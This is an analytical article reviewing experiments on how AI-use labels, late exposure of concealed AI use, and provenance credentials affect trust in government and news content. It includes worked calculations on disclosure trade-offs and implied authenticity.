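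The two experiments had consistent results on persuasion. In Britain, the article that argued only for UBI produced more support than the balanced one, by 0.30 points without the label and 0.31 with it, so the label did not reduce the article's persuasive effect. Readers can doubt some of a text's details and still find its reasoning good.

An honest agency can label a campaign as AI-made without making it much less effective, but this also means citizens cannot count on a label to protect them from a manipulative campaign. The American study used little-known issues, such as importing medicines, because people with weak opinions are easier to persuade. It also named no institutional sender, so a message from a government that the reader already likes or dislikes could work differently.

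Neither experiment shows whether AI text is itself more or less convincing than a civil servant's, because all the groups read the same words. Testing that requires varying the real author and the stated author separately. *When GenAI writes public foresight reports* (2025), in the journal *Public Policy and Administration*, covers reports in which governments set out how the future might develop. Its preregistered online experiment, with 307 participants, examined how perceived and actual authorship affect how convincing people find such reports and how willing they are to read them. Unless each participant judged several reports, a sample that small would be more likely to miss than to detect a penalty the size of the British one.

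### What visitors to Canada.ca chose

From July 4 to 17, 2024, the Canadian Digital Service invited 3% of visitors to Canada.ca, a government website, to take part in a study of this question, and 1,513 Canadians did. Participants saw versions of a page side by side and clicked the one they trusted most, or "Same". Another 957 people from other countries gave similar answers.

The two pictures were a stock photograph of a woman advertising direct deposit and a decorative image of three people with buildings for heads. Neither was made with AI, but the participants didn't know that. The designers picked the second because it looked AI-made, to show the risk of using pictures that people might take for AI.

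Visitors first chose between three wordings of an AI citation, and about 60% trusted all three equally. They then compared the same picture with and without a citation. 40% trusted both versions equally and 22% trusted the version with the citation more, which leaves about 38% who trusted the version without it more. This looks like the label penalty, although a large group had no preference.

The result for text was the opposite. Visitors saw a sentence of plain-language passport law with three styles of citation and picked the style they trusted most. They then compared the sentence with that citation to the same sentence without one, and 68% trusted the version with the AI citation.

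The study has several weaknesses as evidence about trust. Participants were visitors who accepted an invitation, and people with strong feelings about AI may have been more likely to accept. Everyone answered the questions in the same order, so they had already been thinking about AI citations when they reached the key comparison. Asking "which do you trust most" also measures only a preference, not whether participants still found the less popular version acceptable or whether their trust in the Canadian government changed.

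The text result probably differs from the label penalty mainly because visitors saw the two versions side by side. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, people who saw no label had no reason to think about AI. On Canada.ca, visitors saw two identical texts, one with a citation saying AI was used. The obvious conclusion is that AI wrote both and that its use was being hidden in the version without a citation. Visitors were choosing between open and concealed AI use, and most people prefer openness. In ordinary life, people don't see the two versions together.

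Besides disclosing AI use, the long citation style stated that experts had reviewed and modified the summary, and it gave the tool, the date and the prompt. Many participants said they liked the mention of expert review, which fits Altay and Gilardi's finding that the penalty disappears when people know a human was in charge. Some of the 68% may therefore have been responding to the expert review. Each visitor also saw the citation style they had just picked as the most trustworthy, which biases the comparison in its favour.

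People can also prefer labels that don't raise their trust. *Unspectacular Feed* describes a news experiment in which participants wanted detailed disclosures of AI use, human oversight and accountability. Those who got them checked sources more often but reported less trust and took out fewer subscriptions. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), also about news writing, calls it a "transparency dilemma" when labels meant to build trust erode it. So although the Canadian text result is decent evidence that visitors want a label on AI-written text, it is poor evidence that the label would make them trust the page more.

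The comments suggest that people hold text to a stricter standard than images. One participant wrote, "AI is okay for generating images. It is not acceptable for generating text." That makes sense on a site where the text sets out the law on passports and the pictures are mostly decoration. The service chose a short credit for images, "Source: Created with AI", partly because the names of tools and companies had confused some people.

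In the same study, 47% of people said they would trust a custom Canada.ca AI chat tool most, 20% chose Google's and 10% chose Microsoft's Bing, while 23% trusted them all equally. This is encouraging for official chatbots, but the pictures of the tools were not equivalent. The mock-up of the government tool included a question about when the person had applied for a passport and a link to a page for checking the application, whereas the Google and Bing screenshots showed general guidance.

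### Readers who miss the label

On Canada.ca, visitors could hardly overlook the citation, since it was the only difference between the two versions. Someone reading a single page at normal speed may not notice it. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) tested this on 2,870 British adults in *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*. This was another news experiment, so it too provides only indirect evidence about official use.

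All participants read the same article about protests in California from The Conversation, a news site that publishes articles by academics. It came with either a real agency photograph or a closely matched picture from OpenAI's DALL·E. Half of each group saw a line under the picture crediting the photographer or stating that AI had generated the image. Participants could then ask for the site's weekly newsletter, which is a better test of trust than a rating because it commits them to something. They were then asked whether they thought the picture was AI-generated.

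| Picture | Asked for the newsletter | Thought the picture was AI-generated |
|---|---|---|
| Real photograph, no credit | 36.5% | 47.2% |
| Real photograph, with credit | 39.3% | 42.9% |
| AI picture, no label | 37.0% | 45.8% |
| AI picture, with label | 37.2% | 51.6% |

Newsletter requests barely changed. The experiment was large enough to rule out an average effect of more than about 5.5 to 8 percentage points, but not a smaller one. The final column helps explain the small difference. People spent an average of more than 90 seconds on the page, yet only about half of those shown the AI label said afterwards that the picture was AI-generated. Nearly as many said the same of the real photograph. The question had no "unsure" option, so many of these answers were probably guesses.

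People who thought the picture was AI-generated were about 10 percentage points less likely to ask for the newsletter and rated the site lower, even when the photograph was real. Adena and colleagues conclude that people's beliefs about a picture matter more than its actual origin. That is probably right, but those beliefs were not randomly assigned. People who already distrust the media may be more likely both to suspect a fake and to refuse a newsletter.

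To deal with this, they used the randomly assigned captions to estimate the effect of believing a picture was AI-generated. The label made people about 6 points more likely to call the AI picture AI-generated, and the photographer's credit made them about 4 points less likely to say so of the real photograph. From that combined gap of about 10 points, they estimated that the belief lowered ratings of the site, but its effect on newsletter requests was too uncertain to support a conclusion. The estimate assumes that the label works only by changing what people believe about the picture, but some participants applied it to more than the picture. One wrote: "I assume the whole article, not just the photo, is AI generated."

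An agency could run into the same misunderstanding if it put an AI credit under a decorative picture on a page of medical advice that doctors had written. It could easily guard against this by stating who wrote the text. The newsletter measure is less useful for government websites, because people can't switch to another tax authority the way they can leave a news site that puts them off. They may keep using a government website after they have stopped trusting it, so steady visitor numbers would not show that its labels are harmless.

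## Disclosing at once or being found out later

Most experiments on labels compare a labelled message with an unlabelled one, but do not test what happens if the audience later learns that the unlabelled one used AI. A journalist, a whistleblower or an observant reader may reveal this. Late disclosure means that the audience learns of AI use only after seeing the content, and from someone other than the sender. The CDC experiment by Long and colleagues compared late disclosure with an immediate label, and appears to be the only experiment to do so with a government agency as the sender.

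### Five versions of the same four posts

The 1,500 participants were randomly assigned to one of five conditions. They all saw the same four CDC posts in a mock-up of Facebook, Instagram or LinkedIn, and only the information about AI differed between conditions.

| Condition | What participants read about AI |
|---|---|
| Silence | Nothing |
| Denial | A badge and caption stating that the post was not created with AI |
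| Edited | A badge and caption stating that AI had edited the message |
| Generated | A badge and caption stating that AI had generated the message |
| Late disclosure | Nothing until after the fourth post, then a notice that news reports had found the CDC using generative AI for posts like these and deciding not to disclose it |

The researchers invented the news reports. They based the badges on Content Credentials, a scheme by Adobe, Microsoft and other companies for showing where an image came from, so the badges looked like labels people might see online.

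After each post, participants rated its credibility, answered two multiple-choice questions about facts shown in the picture, and could click a link for more information. They rated the CDC's trustworthiness, expertise and transparency only after seeing all four posts. The late group had also read about the concealment by then.

### What a label cost and what exposure cost

The table shows how much each kind of disclosure changed the average rating on a 1 to 7 scale, compared with people who had not learned of any AI use. The plausible ranges come from the published standard errors.

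| Rating | Label on the posts | Exposure afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Credibility of the posts | −0.18 (−0.26 to −0.10) | Rated before the exposure |
| Trustworthiness of the CDC | −0.01 (−0.17 to 0.15) | −0.51 (−0.71 to −0.31) |

The label lowered the posts' credibility by 3% of the scale's length, close to the 4% drop in confidence that Wang and colleagues found for a labelled article in Britain. When the CDC's use of AI was exposed, its trustworthiness rating fell by about half a point.

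Long and colleagues are inconsistent about whether an early label also harms the CDC. They report in their results that disclosure lowered trustworthiness by 0.18 points, but write in their discussion that early disclosure affected only the message, not the source. For trustworthiness, their regression table supports the discussion. The 0.18 comes from a model that combines everyone who learned of the AI use, whether from a badge or from the news reports. A separate model splits them and finds almost no change among people who saw a badge. If the groups were about equal in size, changes of −0.01 in the two badge groups and −0.51 in the group that learned later from the news average to −0.18, so the late group accounts for nearly all of the drop.

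Disclosure lowered ratings of the CDC's expertise by 0.19 points, but the table does not separate early from late disclosure, so the effect of timing is unclear. If the whole drop came from the late group, being found out later lowered the rating by nearly 0.6 points and the upfront badge had no effect. If the drop was even across the groups, the upfront badge also made the agency look slightly less competent.

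People who saw a badge rated the CDC's transparency 0.11 points higher than people who had learned of no AI use, a gap that chance could explain. They rated it clearly higher than people who had read the news reports. On this evidence, an agency that labels its posts avoids losing trust but may not gain any.

The half-point loss followed a notice that described AI use, a deliberate decision to hide it, and discovery by the press, which limits how widely the result applies. AI use alone barely lowered the CDC's perceived trustworthiness, so people were probably reacting to the concealment. An agency that noticed an unlabelled post a week later and corrected it unprompted might lose much less trust, but the experiment didn't test that.

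### "Edited", "generated" and "not created with AI"

Using the gentler word "edited" instead of "generated" did not reduce the loss of credibility here. The "edited" label lowered credibility by 0.20 points and the "generated" label by 0.16, a difference well within chance. Altay and Gilardi's definitions did remove the label penalty, but a single word in a caption conveys far less than a definition.

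Other wordings of a disclosure may do better. Florida State University's *New Research on the Effects of AI Disclosure* describes an experiment, published in the journal *Journalism*, in which people found messages labelled "AI-assisted" more credible than messages labelled "AI-generated". "Assisted" implies that a person did the work, whereas "edited by AI" could suggest that a machine made the final decisions about something a person wrote. Long explanations can also lower trust, as detailed notices did in the news experiment in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, where one-line notices left readers' trust unchanged.

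Posts with a "not created with AI" badge scored 0.23 points higher than posts with an AI label, and posts with no statement about AI use scored 0.16 points higher. Chance could explain the 0.07-point difference between the badge and no statement. Long and colleagues take this, together with their descriptive results, as a sign that people did not suspect AI when nobody mentioned it. That is probably true of these posts, but people might still recognise posts that AI had actually made.

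### How much less people learned

The abstract's claim that people who saw an AI label retained 17% less information is based on a misreading of the statistics. If it were correct, it would be the study's most worrying result for a health agency, since a post about strep throat is meant to help parents remember the signs.

Long and colleagues used a logistic model to estimate changes in the odds of a correct answer, meaning the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. The coefficient for an early label was −0.19, which multiplies the odds by *e*^(−0.19), or about 0.83. The label therefore lowered the odds of a correct answer by 17%, which does not mean that people knew 17% less.

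Participants answered 6.32 of the 8 questions correctly on average, or 79%, which gives odds of 0.79 ÷ 0.21, or 3.76. Multiplying by the odds ratio of 0.83 gives about 3.11, or a 76% chance of a correct answer. The label therefore lowered scores by about 3 percentage points, or a quarter of one question out of eight. A 17% drop in correct answers would have been more than one whole question. Given the standard error, the drop could be anywhere from about 1 to 6 points. The model also adjusts for differences between people and questions, which tends to make the change in the overall average a little smaller than this conversion suggests.

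A loss of 3 points is still worth knowing about if a campaign reaches millions of people. The badge does not seem to have caused the loss by distracting people, because the denial badge looked the same and people who saw it learned as much as those who saw no badge. People may read less carefully once they think a machine wrote something. The label made no measurable difference to clicks on the link, but participants averaged only 0.31 clicks in four opportunities, so there were few clicks to affect.

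### Other experiments on being found out

Long and colleagues presented the CDC experiment at a communication conference in August 2025, and it does not appear to have come out in a journal since. Nobody seems to have repeated it with another public body, and the closest thing to a replication is about news.

*Perceptions of AI-generated news* (Long, 2025) tested 997 people. Bylines crediting AI, alone or with a person, made no significant difference to credibility, readability or usefulness compared with a human byline. When participants learned afterwards that AI use had been concealed, they rated both the content and the source as less credible. The CDC experiment could not show whether exposure damages the credibility of the message as well as the sender. The news results are preliminary, and the same researcher led both experiments, so they are not an independent check.

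Schilke and Reimann's 13 experiments on workplaces, classrooms and businesses independently support the ranking. Their paper, *The transparency dilemma*, reports that exposure by a third party damaged trust more than disclosure did, but disclosure also reduced trust. According to Ober (2025), in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, students trusted a professor 16% less on learning that AI had helped with grading, investors trusted firms 18% less when advertisements disclosed AI, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. Trust still fell when the disclosure said that AI had only proofread the work or that a person had checked it.

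The CDC may have escaped this penalty because students expect a professor to grade their work personally, while few people picture a particular official behind an Instagram post about melanoma. An experiment also suggests that people can think less of an object without thinking less of the person connected to it. Long, in *Perceptions of AI-generated profile pictures*, found that an AI label lowered the perceived quality of the picture but on average did not change how trustworthy the person in it seemed.

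If that explanation is right, official messages meant to come from a particular person should lose more trust when readers learn that AI helped write them. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2025) had 261 people in Japan rate the supposed author of several texts. They then told participants that AI had generated or edited some percentage of each text and asked them to rate the author again. Ratings of trustworthiness fell more when the percentage was higher, and fell most for letters of thanks, encouragement and friendship. One participant doubted the sincerity of an apology because AI had contributed 10% of it. A mayor's letter of condolence is closer to those letters than to a post about antibiotics. However, the experiment had no group that learned of the AI use before reading, so it cannot show how much of the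 fall came from learning about it afterward.

### When silence pays

These results allow a rough calculation. Suppose an early label lowers trustworthiness by *e* points, exposure lowers it by *l* points, and *p* is the chance that someone exposes the concealment. Silence then lowers trustworthiness by *p* × *l* points on average, compared with *e* points for disclosure. Disclosure therefore preserves more trust on average whenever *p* is greater than *e* ÷ *l*.

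With the CDC figures, the break-even chance of exposure is 0.01 ÷ 0.51, or about 2%, so an agency that cared only about its own trustworthiness should label its posts if it thought the chance of exposure was higher than that. The threshold is this low because *e* is estimated to be almost zero, which is less certain than it looks. If a label really lowered trustworthiness by 0.17 points, the upper end of the plausible range, the threshold would be 33%. It could be higher still in settings like Schilke and Reimann's, where an early admission reduces trust a good deal. For example, if exposure reduced trust one and a half times as much as admission, silence would preserve more trust on average unless the chance of exposure was above two-thirds.

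The label also makes the message 0.18 points less credible, whether or not anyone would have found out about the AI use. If the agency would give up *w* points of trustworthiness to save one point of message credibility, the total loss from labeling is *e* + 0.18*w*, and the break-even chance of exposure is that total divided by *l*.

| Weight on message credibility (*w*) | Disclose if the chance of exposure is above |
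|---|---|
| 0 | 2% |
| 0.5 | 20% |
| 1 | 37% |
| 2 | 73% |
| 3 | Never: the label always costs more |

So the trade-off is much closer than the trust figures alone imply. If an agency gives the two kinds of credibility equal weight, labelling is the better choice only when the chance of exposure is above one in three. The small loss in learning raises that threshold slightly.

The weight *w* can be hard to choose, as with a flood warning. If people believe tonight's warning, it may save lives, which is a reason to set *w* high. But the agency will have to issue more warnings next year, and a reputation for hiding things would make people less likely to believe them.

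Three features of the experiment also affect the calculation:

- Everyone in the late group read about the concealment. In real life many people would never see the story. If only a quarter of the audience did, the average loss from exposure would fall to about 0.13 points, less than the cost of labelling at equal weights.

- Real labels miss people too. König, Podszun and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptions of AI-generated informational texts and effects of the source*, gave 774 people short nutrition texts, and only 41.5% of those with an AI notice noticed it. The notice did not change their ratings. If 0.18 is the loss among people who notice a label, and only about 40% do, the label becomes cheap enough for disclosure to pay again, at a chance of exposure above roughly 60%.

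- The late group rated the posts too early for exposure to affect them. If exposure also lowered the credibility of posts still in circulation by 0.18 points, as the news experiment suggests it might, the 37% threshold would fall to 28%.

These calculations count only the risk that concealment poses to the agency's reputation. A low chance of exposure helps the agency but not the people it is misleading. Long and colleagues call non-disclosure ethically questionable and consider it sounder to avoid AI in health messages unless gains in efficiency, quality or personalisation make up for the drawbacks. An agency that writes its own posts avoids the losses from both disclosure and exposure, and it can fairly ask whether AI would improve a post by more than the 0.18 points that the label takes away.

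### How likely exposure is

Nobody has measured *p*, the chance of being found out, for public bodies, and it probably varies a lot with the content. A sentence that AI has tidied up may never attract attention. An altered picture of a real event is riskier because other people may have the original. People discovered, for example, that the White House had altered an arrest photograph in January 2026.

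The chance of being found out grows with use. If each unlabelled AI post carried an independent 1% risk of exposure, the total risk would pass 37% after 46 posts and reach 63% after 100. In practice the risks are not independent, since one leaked memo could expose every post at once. An agency that uses AI regularly will therefore probably be found out eventually, even if the risk from each post is small. An agency may also fail to disclose AI use because staff have not told the press office about it. An article from the University of Arizona mentions a global survey of 13,000 people in which about half had used AI at work, often for tasks such as writing emails.

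US agencies also publish some of the evidence themselves, in a federal inventory of their AI uses. According to Schneier on Security's *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning*, the inventory has 70 entries for translation alone, up from 58 in the Biden administration's 2024 list. An inventory does not identify individual posts made with AI, but a reporter could use it as a starting point, and an agency accused of secrecy could cite it.

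### Other agencies, topics and times

The exposure penalty was measured for only one agency, which people rated highly. An agency that people already distrust has less trust to lose, so by the same calculation silence would seem less harmful to it. That incentive is unfortunate, because such an agency has the most reason to avoid confirming people's suspicions. After the partisan swing in Americans' trust between 2024 and 2026, the same experiment on the CDC could easily produce different numbers, and the average might hide opposite reactions by party.

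The topics were also mild, since hardly anyone has a political stake in hearing loss. If reporters found that a health agency had concealed AI use in posts about vaccines, opponents would have a reason to keep publicizing it, and people who already doubted the advice might take the concealment as proof that they were right. Exposure would probably reduce trust more on a topic like vaccines, but labeling the posts from the start might also do more harm there.

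The penalties for disclosing AI use and for being found out could both change over time. Participants rated the CDC immediately, whereas a real exposure might come months later, when most readers had forgotten the posts, or it might stay in the news for weeks. Ober reports that the penalty for disclosing may also fade as AI becomes more common and better understood. If it does, and people still resent concealment, the case for early disclosure will get stronger.

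An agency could also disclose its AI use in general without labelling each message. *The AI Transparency Trap*, an article on the website of Van Buren County, Michigan, discusses the trust penalty and discloses that AI already affects how the county drafts reports and manages public communications. A general notice like this would make a later accusation of secrecy harder to sustain, but a resident who had never seen it might still feel deceived on learning that AI wrote a letter. No experiment has tested whether a general notice makes that reaction less likely.

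## How labels change belief in unlabelled content

When some pictures carry an AI label, people may assume that unlabelled ones are real. Researchers call this implied authenticity. It matters to governments because few public bodies are likely to label everything they make or alter with AI. For example, a transport ministry might label an AI-generated picture of a planned bridge, then later post an unlabelled photograph of flood damage that its staff have altered with AI. Readers who remember the label would have a reason to think the photograph is unaltered, so labelling the bridge picture would make the flood photograph more misleading.

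The idea that labels can raise belief in unlabelled content comes from research on fact-checking. In 2020 Pennycook and colleagues found that when only some false headlines carried a warning, belief in those headlines fell by 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1, while belief in the unmarked ones rose by 0.011. According to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), the effect persists even when researchers explain the labelling policy to participants. First Draft, a non-profit that worked on misinformation, raised the same worry about AI labels in *There are lots of ways to label AI content*, asking whether they would create an "implied un-manipulated effect".

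### How much an unlabelled picture should gain

Some extra belief in unlabelled pictures is reasonable, because every correct label takes a synthetic picture out of the unlabelled pile. Let *s* be the share of pictures in a feed that are synthetic and *c* the share of those that carry a label, and assume that no real picture carries one by mistake. The labelled pictures are then a share *sc* of the feed, which leaves 1 − *sc* without a label. Of the whole feed, *s*(1 − *c*) is synthetic and unlabelled. The chance that an unlabelled picture is synthetic is therefore:

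*s*(1 − *c*) ÷ (1 − *sc*)

In a feed of 1,000 pictures, 200 of them synthetic, labelling 80% of the synthetic ones leaves 40 synthetic pictures among the 840 without labels, or about 5%. If labels cover only half, 100 of the 900 unlabelled pictures are synthetic, or 11%. Without any labels, the figure is 20%. Viewers are therefore right to trust unlabelled pictures somewhat more when others are labelled, but wrong to treat them as certainly real, as if every synthetic picture had a label.

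Audits of social media give realistic estimates of how much content is AI-generated and how much of it is labelled. *Synthetic Politics* estimated that about 12% of the images people shared on X around the 2024 US election were AI-generated. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025), a report by the research group AI Forensics, found AI content in roughly 25% of top search results for common hashtags on TikTok and Instagram in June 2025. It found labels on only three of thirteen AI posts on Instagram. For *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues uploaded output from ten AI tools to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, and the platforms labelled 61% of it. Platforms labelled only 33% of the deepfakes that experts identified in posts on sensitive subjects, and these deepfakes had a median of 160,000 views.

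The table applies the formula to these figures.

| Share of synthetic pictures with a label | Chance an unlabelled picture is synthetic, if 12% of the feed is | The same, if 25% of the feed is |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 25% |
| 23% (the Instagram posts) | 9% | 20% |
| 33% (the deepfakes) | 8% | 18% |
| 61% (the test uploads) | 5% | 12% |

Given the share of deepfakes that the auditors found labelled, a missing label is weak evidence that a picture is real. This estimate is rough because it combines figures from different platforms and years, and some of the posts were videos.

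### What labels did to unlabelled pictures in Germany

Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, measured how much people's belief changes. In April 2025 they showed 877 German Instagram users twelve mock Instagram posts, most of them about politics. Six contained real news photographs, and six contained pictures that AI had generated or altered, such as one of the boxer Mike Tyson holding a Palestinian flag in the ring.

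One randomly chosen group saw no labels. In a second group, three of the six AI pictures carried the process label "AI-generated", and in a third group three carried the harm label "Misleading". The computer picked which three to label at random for each person. For every post, participants said whether the event in the picture had really happened, and the researchers converted the answers to a scale from 0 (definitely not) to 1 (definitely).

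| Pictures | Change in belief, compared with the group that saw no labels |
|---|---|
| AI pictures labelled "AI-generated" | −0.091 |
| AI pictures labelled "Misleading" | −0.093 |
| All unlabelled pictures | +0.019 |
| Real photographs only | +0.024 |
| Unlabelled AI pictures only | +0.011 |

Labelling some images increased belief in unlabelled ones, an effect called implied authenticity. The increase was 0.019 (plausible range 0.006 to 0.031), about a fifth of the size of the labels' direct effect. It was statistically clear for real photographs, but chance could explain the increase for unlabelled AI images. The experiment was too small to determine whether the two increases differ.

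On these figures the labels did more good than harm, even though they covered only half of the AI pictures. Average belief in the AI pictures fell by about 0.04, since the three labelled ones lost 0.092 and the three unlabelled ones gained 0.011. Belief in real photographs rose by 0.024, so the gap between the two widened. Even if every unlabelled AI picture gained the full 0.019, labels would still reduce average belief in AI pictures as long as they covered more than about 17% of them (0.019 ÷ (0.019 + 0.092)). Instagram labelled only 14% of test uploads in an earlier 2026 trial that Rijsbosch and colleagues describe. However, people may draw weaker conclusions from a missing label when labels are that rare, which would lower the threshold.

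The 0.019 may also understate the effect. The posts came in random order, so on average a quarter of the unlabelled posts appeared before a participant had seen any label. Pawelczyk and colleagues describe their calculation in two ways, but their equation counts those early posts as if the labels could already have influenced them. If they followed the equation, the gain after a first label was closer to 0.025. The participants were young, with an average age of 31, and only 3% placed themselves on the political right.

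Two other projects had different results on how general the effect is. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two experiments on political news posts, with 11,044 people in total, in which partial labelling again made unlabelled content seem more authentic. *It Works When It Works* found almost no overall effect on unlabelled synthetic pictures. It suggests that labels implied unlabelled pictures were authentic, but also reminded people that fakes were circulating, which made them more sceptical of everything. Altay and Gilardi did not find a spillover for headlines either. Implied authenticity is probably a real but small effect for pictures, and general suspicion may cancel it out in some feeds.

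### Real photographs with false captions

A picture's origin and the truth of its caption are separate matters. For example, an old photograph of a flood is real even if its caption falsely dates it to last night. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025, published at a conference in April 2026), Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues asked 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union to judge whether the claims in 24 social media posts were true. Half of the posts had real photographs and half had AI pictures, and in each group half of the claims were true.

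A control group saw no labels. A second group saw the label "AI-Generated" on every AI picture and on no real photographs. For a third group, one in three AI pictures had no label and one in three real photographs was labelled as AI. The table compares the two groups that saw labels with the control group. The percentage-point figures are approximate and were calculated here from the published model for a typical person and post.

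| Picture | Claim | Change in correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| AI | False | Up about 3 points |
| AI | True | Down about 5 points |
| Real | False | Down about 3 points |
| Real | True | No clear change |

Participants seem to have taken "AI-Generated" to mean false and no label to mean true. This helped them judge false claims beside AI pictures, but it hurt their judgement of true claims beside AI pictures and false claims beside unlabelled ones. In the last case, implied authenticity extended from the picture to the caption. Overall, people who saw labels were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. They scored 0.41 on the standard measure of this ability, where 0 is pure guessing, compared with 0.47 for people who saw no labels. For someone with no leaning towards either answer, that means being right 58% of the time instead of 59%. The difference was only just statistically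 significant.

In the idw announcement *Transparency Is Not the Same as Truth* (Koltermann, 2026), Höltervennhoff suggests that labels make people more cautious but not more accurate. The survey supports the point about accuracy better than the point about caution, because the groups were equally inclined to call a claim false, though the labels changed which claims people doubted.

Both kinds of harm could affect a public body. Once platforms label AI pictures, more people may believe a false caption about a government on an old photograph, and fewer may believe a health agency's correct advice if the agency illustrates it with an AI picture. The second result is less certain, because the researchers could not find enough true posts with AI pictures and made them by rewriting the captions of false ones. They had also told participants that the task was to spot false claims.

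An experiment in China found a different pattern for text. The researchers had GPT-4 write eight posts about food safety and disease, four accurate and four false, in the style of Weibo, a Chinese social network. Each of 433 participants rated all eight for credibility from 1 to 5, and randomly chosen posts carried a red notice saying that a check had detected AI writing. The notice lowered the credibility of accurate posts by 0.21 points, in line with the label penalty, but raised the credibility of false posts.

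The researchers suggest that Chinese readers associate AI with objectivity, which makes false posts that sound factual more believable. The notice may also have simply made people less sure. In a trial run, the accurate posts had scored above 3.5 and the false ones between 1.5 and 2.5, so extra uncertainty would lower scores for accurate posts and raise them for false ones. The gain for false posts should be replicated before anyone relies on it, because the study used only eight posts and Altay and Gilardi found the same drop for true and false headlines. The loss for accurate posts fits the other evidence.

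### "AI-generated" or "misleading"

Pawelczyk and colleagues predicted that harm labels would produce more implied authenticity than process labels. A missing "Misleading" label suggests that someone has checked the content and found nothing wrong. However, they reported the gain for unlabelled pictures with both label groups combined. The direct effects of the two labels were almost identical, but the "Misleading" label also included small print disclosing that the post contained AI-generated media, so the comparison does not fully separate harm labels from process labels.

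*Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) separated the two kinds of label more carefully, in experiments with 7,579 Americans in late 2023. Each participant saw one post containing an AI picture that journalists or fact-checkers had already found misleading. The post had either no label or one of several. After an unrelated task, participants rated how much they believed the post's main claim. The effects below are in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers varied.

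- In the first experiment, "AI-Generated" lowered belief by 0.14, "False" by 0.23 and "Manipulated" by 0.27.

- In the second, a label combining "misleading" with AI generation lowered belief by 0.34. This was less than the sum of the two parts, although chance could explain the shortfall.

The "False" and "Manipulated" labels made people less willing to share the post, while "AI-Generated" had little effect. In the second experiment, participants rated "AI-Generated" as more helpful than "Misleading" for judging whether the content was true, although it describes only how the picture was made. Each person saw only one post, so the experiments could not measure implied authenticity, though the researchers warn that patchy labelling might cause it.

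A ministry is unlikely to label its own picture "misleading", because it could choose not to publish it. Harm labels on official content will therefore come mostly from platforms and fact-checkers, while ministries choose between process labels. Wittenberg's sharing result matters for that choice. If people share a labelled official picture as readily as an unlabelled one, copies will spread, and any that lose the label will add to the unlabelled synthetic pictures in circulation.

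### When a government applies the label

None of these experiments used a government as the sender or measured trust in institutions. The German experiment and Höltervennhoff's survey blurred the account names, and the Chinese experiment removed them. Labels on official posts would probably affect message credibility in the same direction, with people believing labelled pictures less and unlabelled ones a little more or no more. The effects may differ in size, because people who see a ministry's post also know who sent it.

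Who applies the label probably matters too. Höltervennhoff and colleagues told participants that the platform had a system for labelling pictures that might be AI-generated, and people generally know that such systems miss some. A ministry is supposed to know which of its own pictures involved AI, so readers may treat a missing label as the ministry's assurance that the picture is real. Implied authenticity could then be stronger for a trusted ministry than for a platform, and readers could be angrier if they learned that an unlabelled picture was made with AI. The closest evidence is from the 18 people in Höltervennhoff's focus groups, who thought that mislabelled AI pictures from otherwise credible institutions would strongly erode their trust in those institutions.

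Mixing labelled and unlabelled content may also make the label itself more damaging. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* describes an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues with host profiles from Airbnb, the home-rental site. Humans wrote all the profiles, but the researchers presented some as AI-written. This lowered trust only when participants believed they were seeing a mixture of AI and human profiles. An agency that labels only some of its pictures creates the same kind of mixture.

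An agency has one advantage over a platform: it can try to label every synthetic picture it publishes. If it posts 1,000 pictures a year and labels 45 of the 50 synthetic ones, only 5 of the 955 unlabelled pictures will be synthetic, or about 0.5%. Readers would then be right to trust its unlabelled pictures. But if staff label cartoons and overlook altered photographs of real events, the five they miss will include the pictures most likely to mislead. Most people in the focus groups wanted labels on all AI images, but they disagreed about minor edits such as background improvements. An agency would need a rule for these edits, and publishing the rule may not be enough, since the implied truth effect persisted after an explanation.

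### Proving what is real

The opposite approach is to mark genuine content. Pennycook and colleagues also tested a "verified" label alongside their warnings, and it removed the implied truth effect, presumably because unmarked headlines no longer looked approved. For pictures, the main method uses provenance data, which is attached to or hidden in a file and shows where it came from and how it was edited. An industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), maintains a standard for recording this data, which users see under the name Content Credentials.

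A ministry's photograph of a flood would go through these steps:

1. The camera, or the program that exports the file, writes a record of what made the picture and when, including any use of AI that it knows about.

2. The software calculates a short code from the file's contents, which would come out differently if anyone changed the picture. It then signs the record and the code with a secret digital key. A certificate from an approved authority connects the key to its owner.

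3. Each later program adds its own signed record. Fotoware's *What is C2PA?*, a guide by a company that sells image-management software, gives the example of Photoshop recording that a photographer cropped the picture.

4. A reader's software recalculates the code, checks the signatures and displays the history. If someone has swapped the flood for a worse one without signing the change, the codes no longer match.

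C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) describes a testing programme for products that create or check credentials and for the authorities that issue certificates. An agency can choose from a public list of products that have passed.

A valid signature shows who signed a file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the picture is true. A ministry could validly sign a staged scene or an altered photograph. The equipment can also fail. According to Wikiwand's *Content Credentials*, Nikon revoked its certificates in 2025 after someone discovered a flaw in the Z6 III camera that let users combine false images with authentic photographs and still get a valid signature.

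Readers can misunderstand credentials as they do labels. Höltervennhoff and colleagues describe an experiment with C2PA-style markers in which participants confused the credibility of the marker with that of the picture. A mark of authenticity may also do little to make content more believable, as with the "not created with AI" badge on the CDC posts, though it might help more with a genuine picture that looks artificial, like the one on Canada.ca.

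### What gets lost on the way to the reader

The signed record is stored in the file, so a screenshot does not include it. Many platforms also remove it from uploads. Rijsbosch and colleagues found that the four platforms they tested commonly stripped provenance data from AI pictures after upload, sometimes after using it to decide on a label. The platform's label may then be the only sign left that the picture is AI-made, and it may disappear too if someone downloads the picture and posts it elsewhere.

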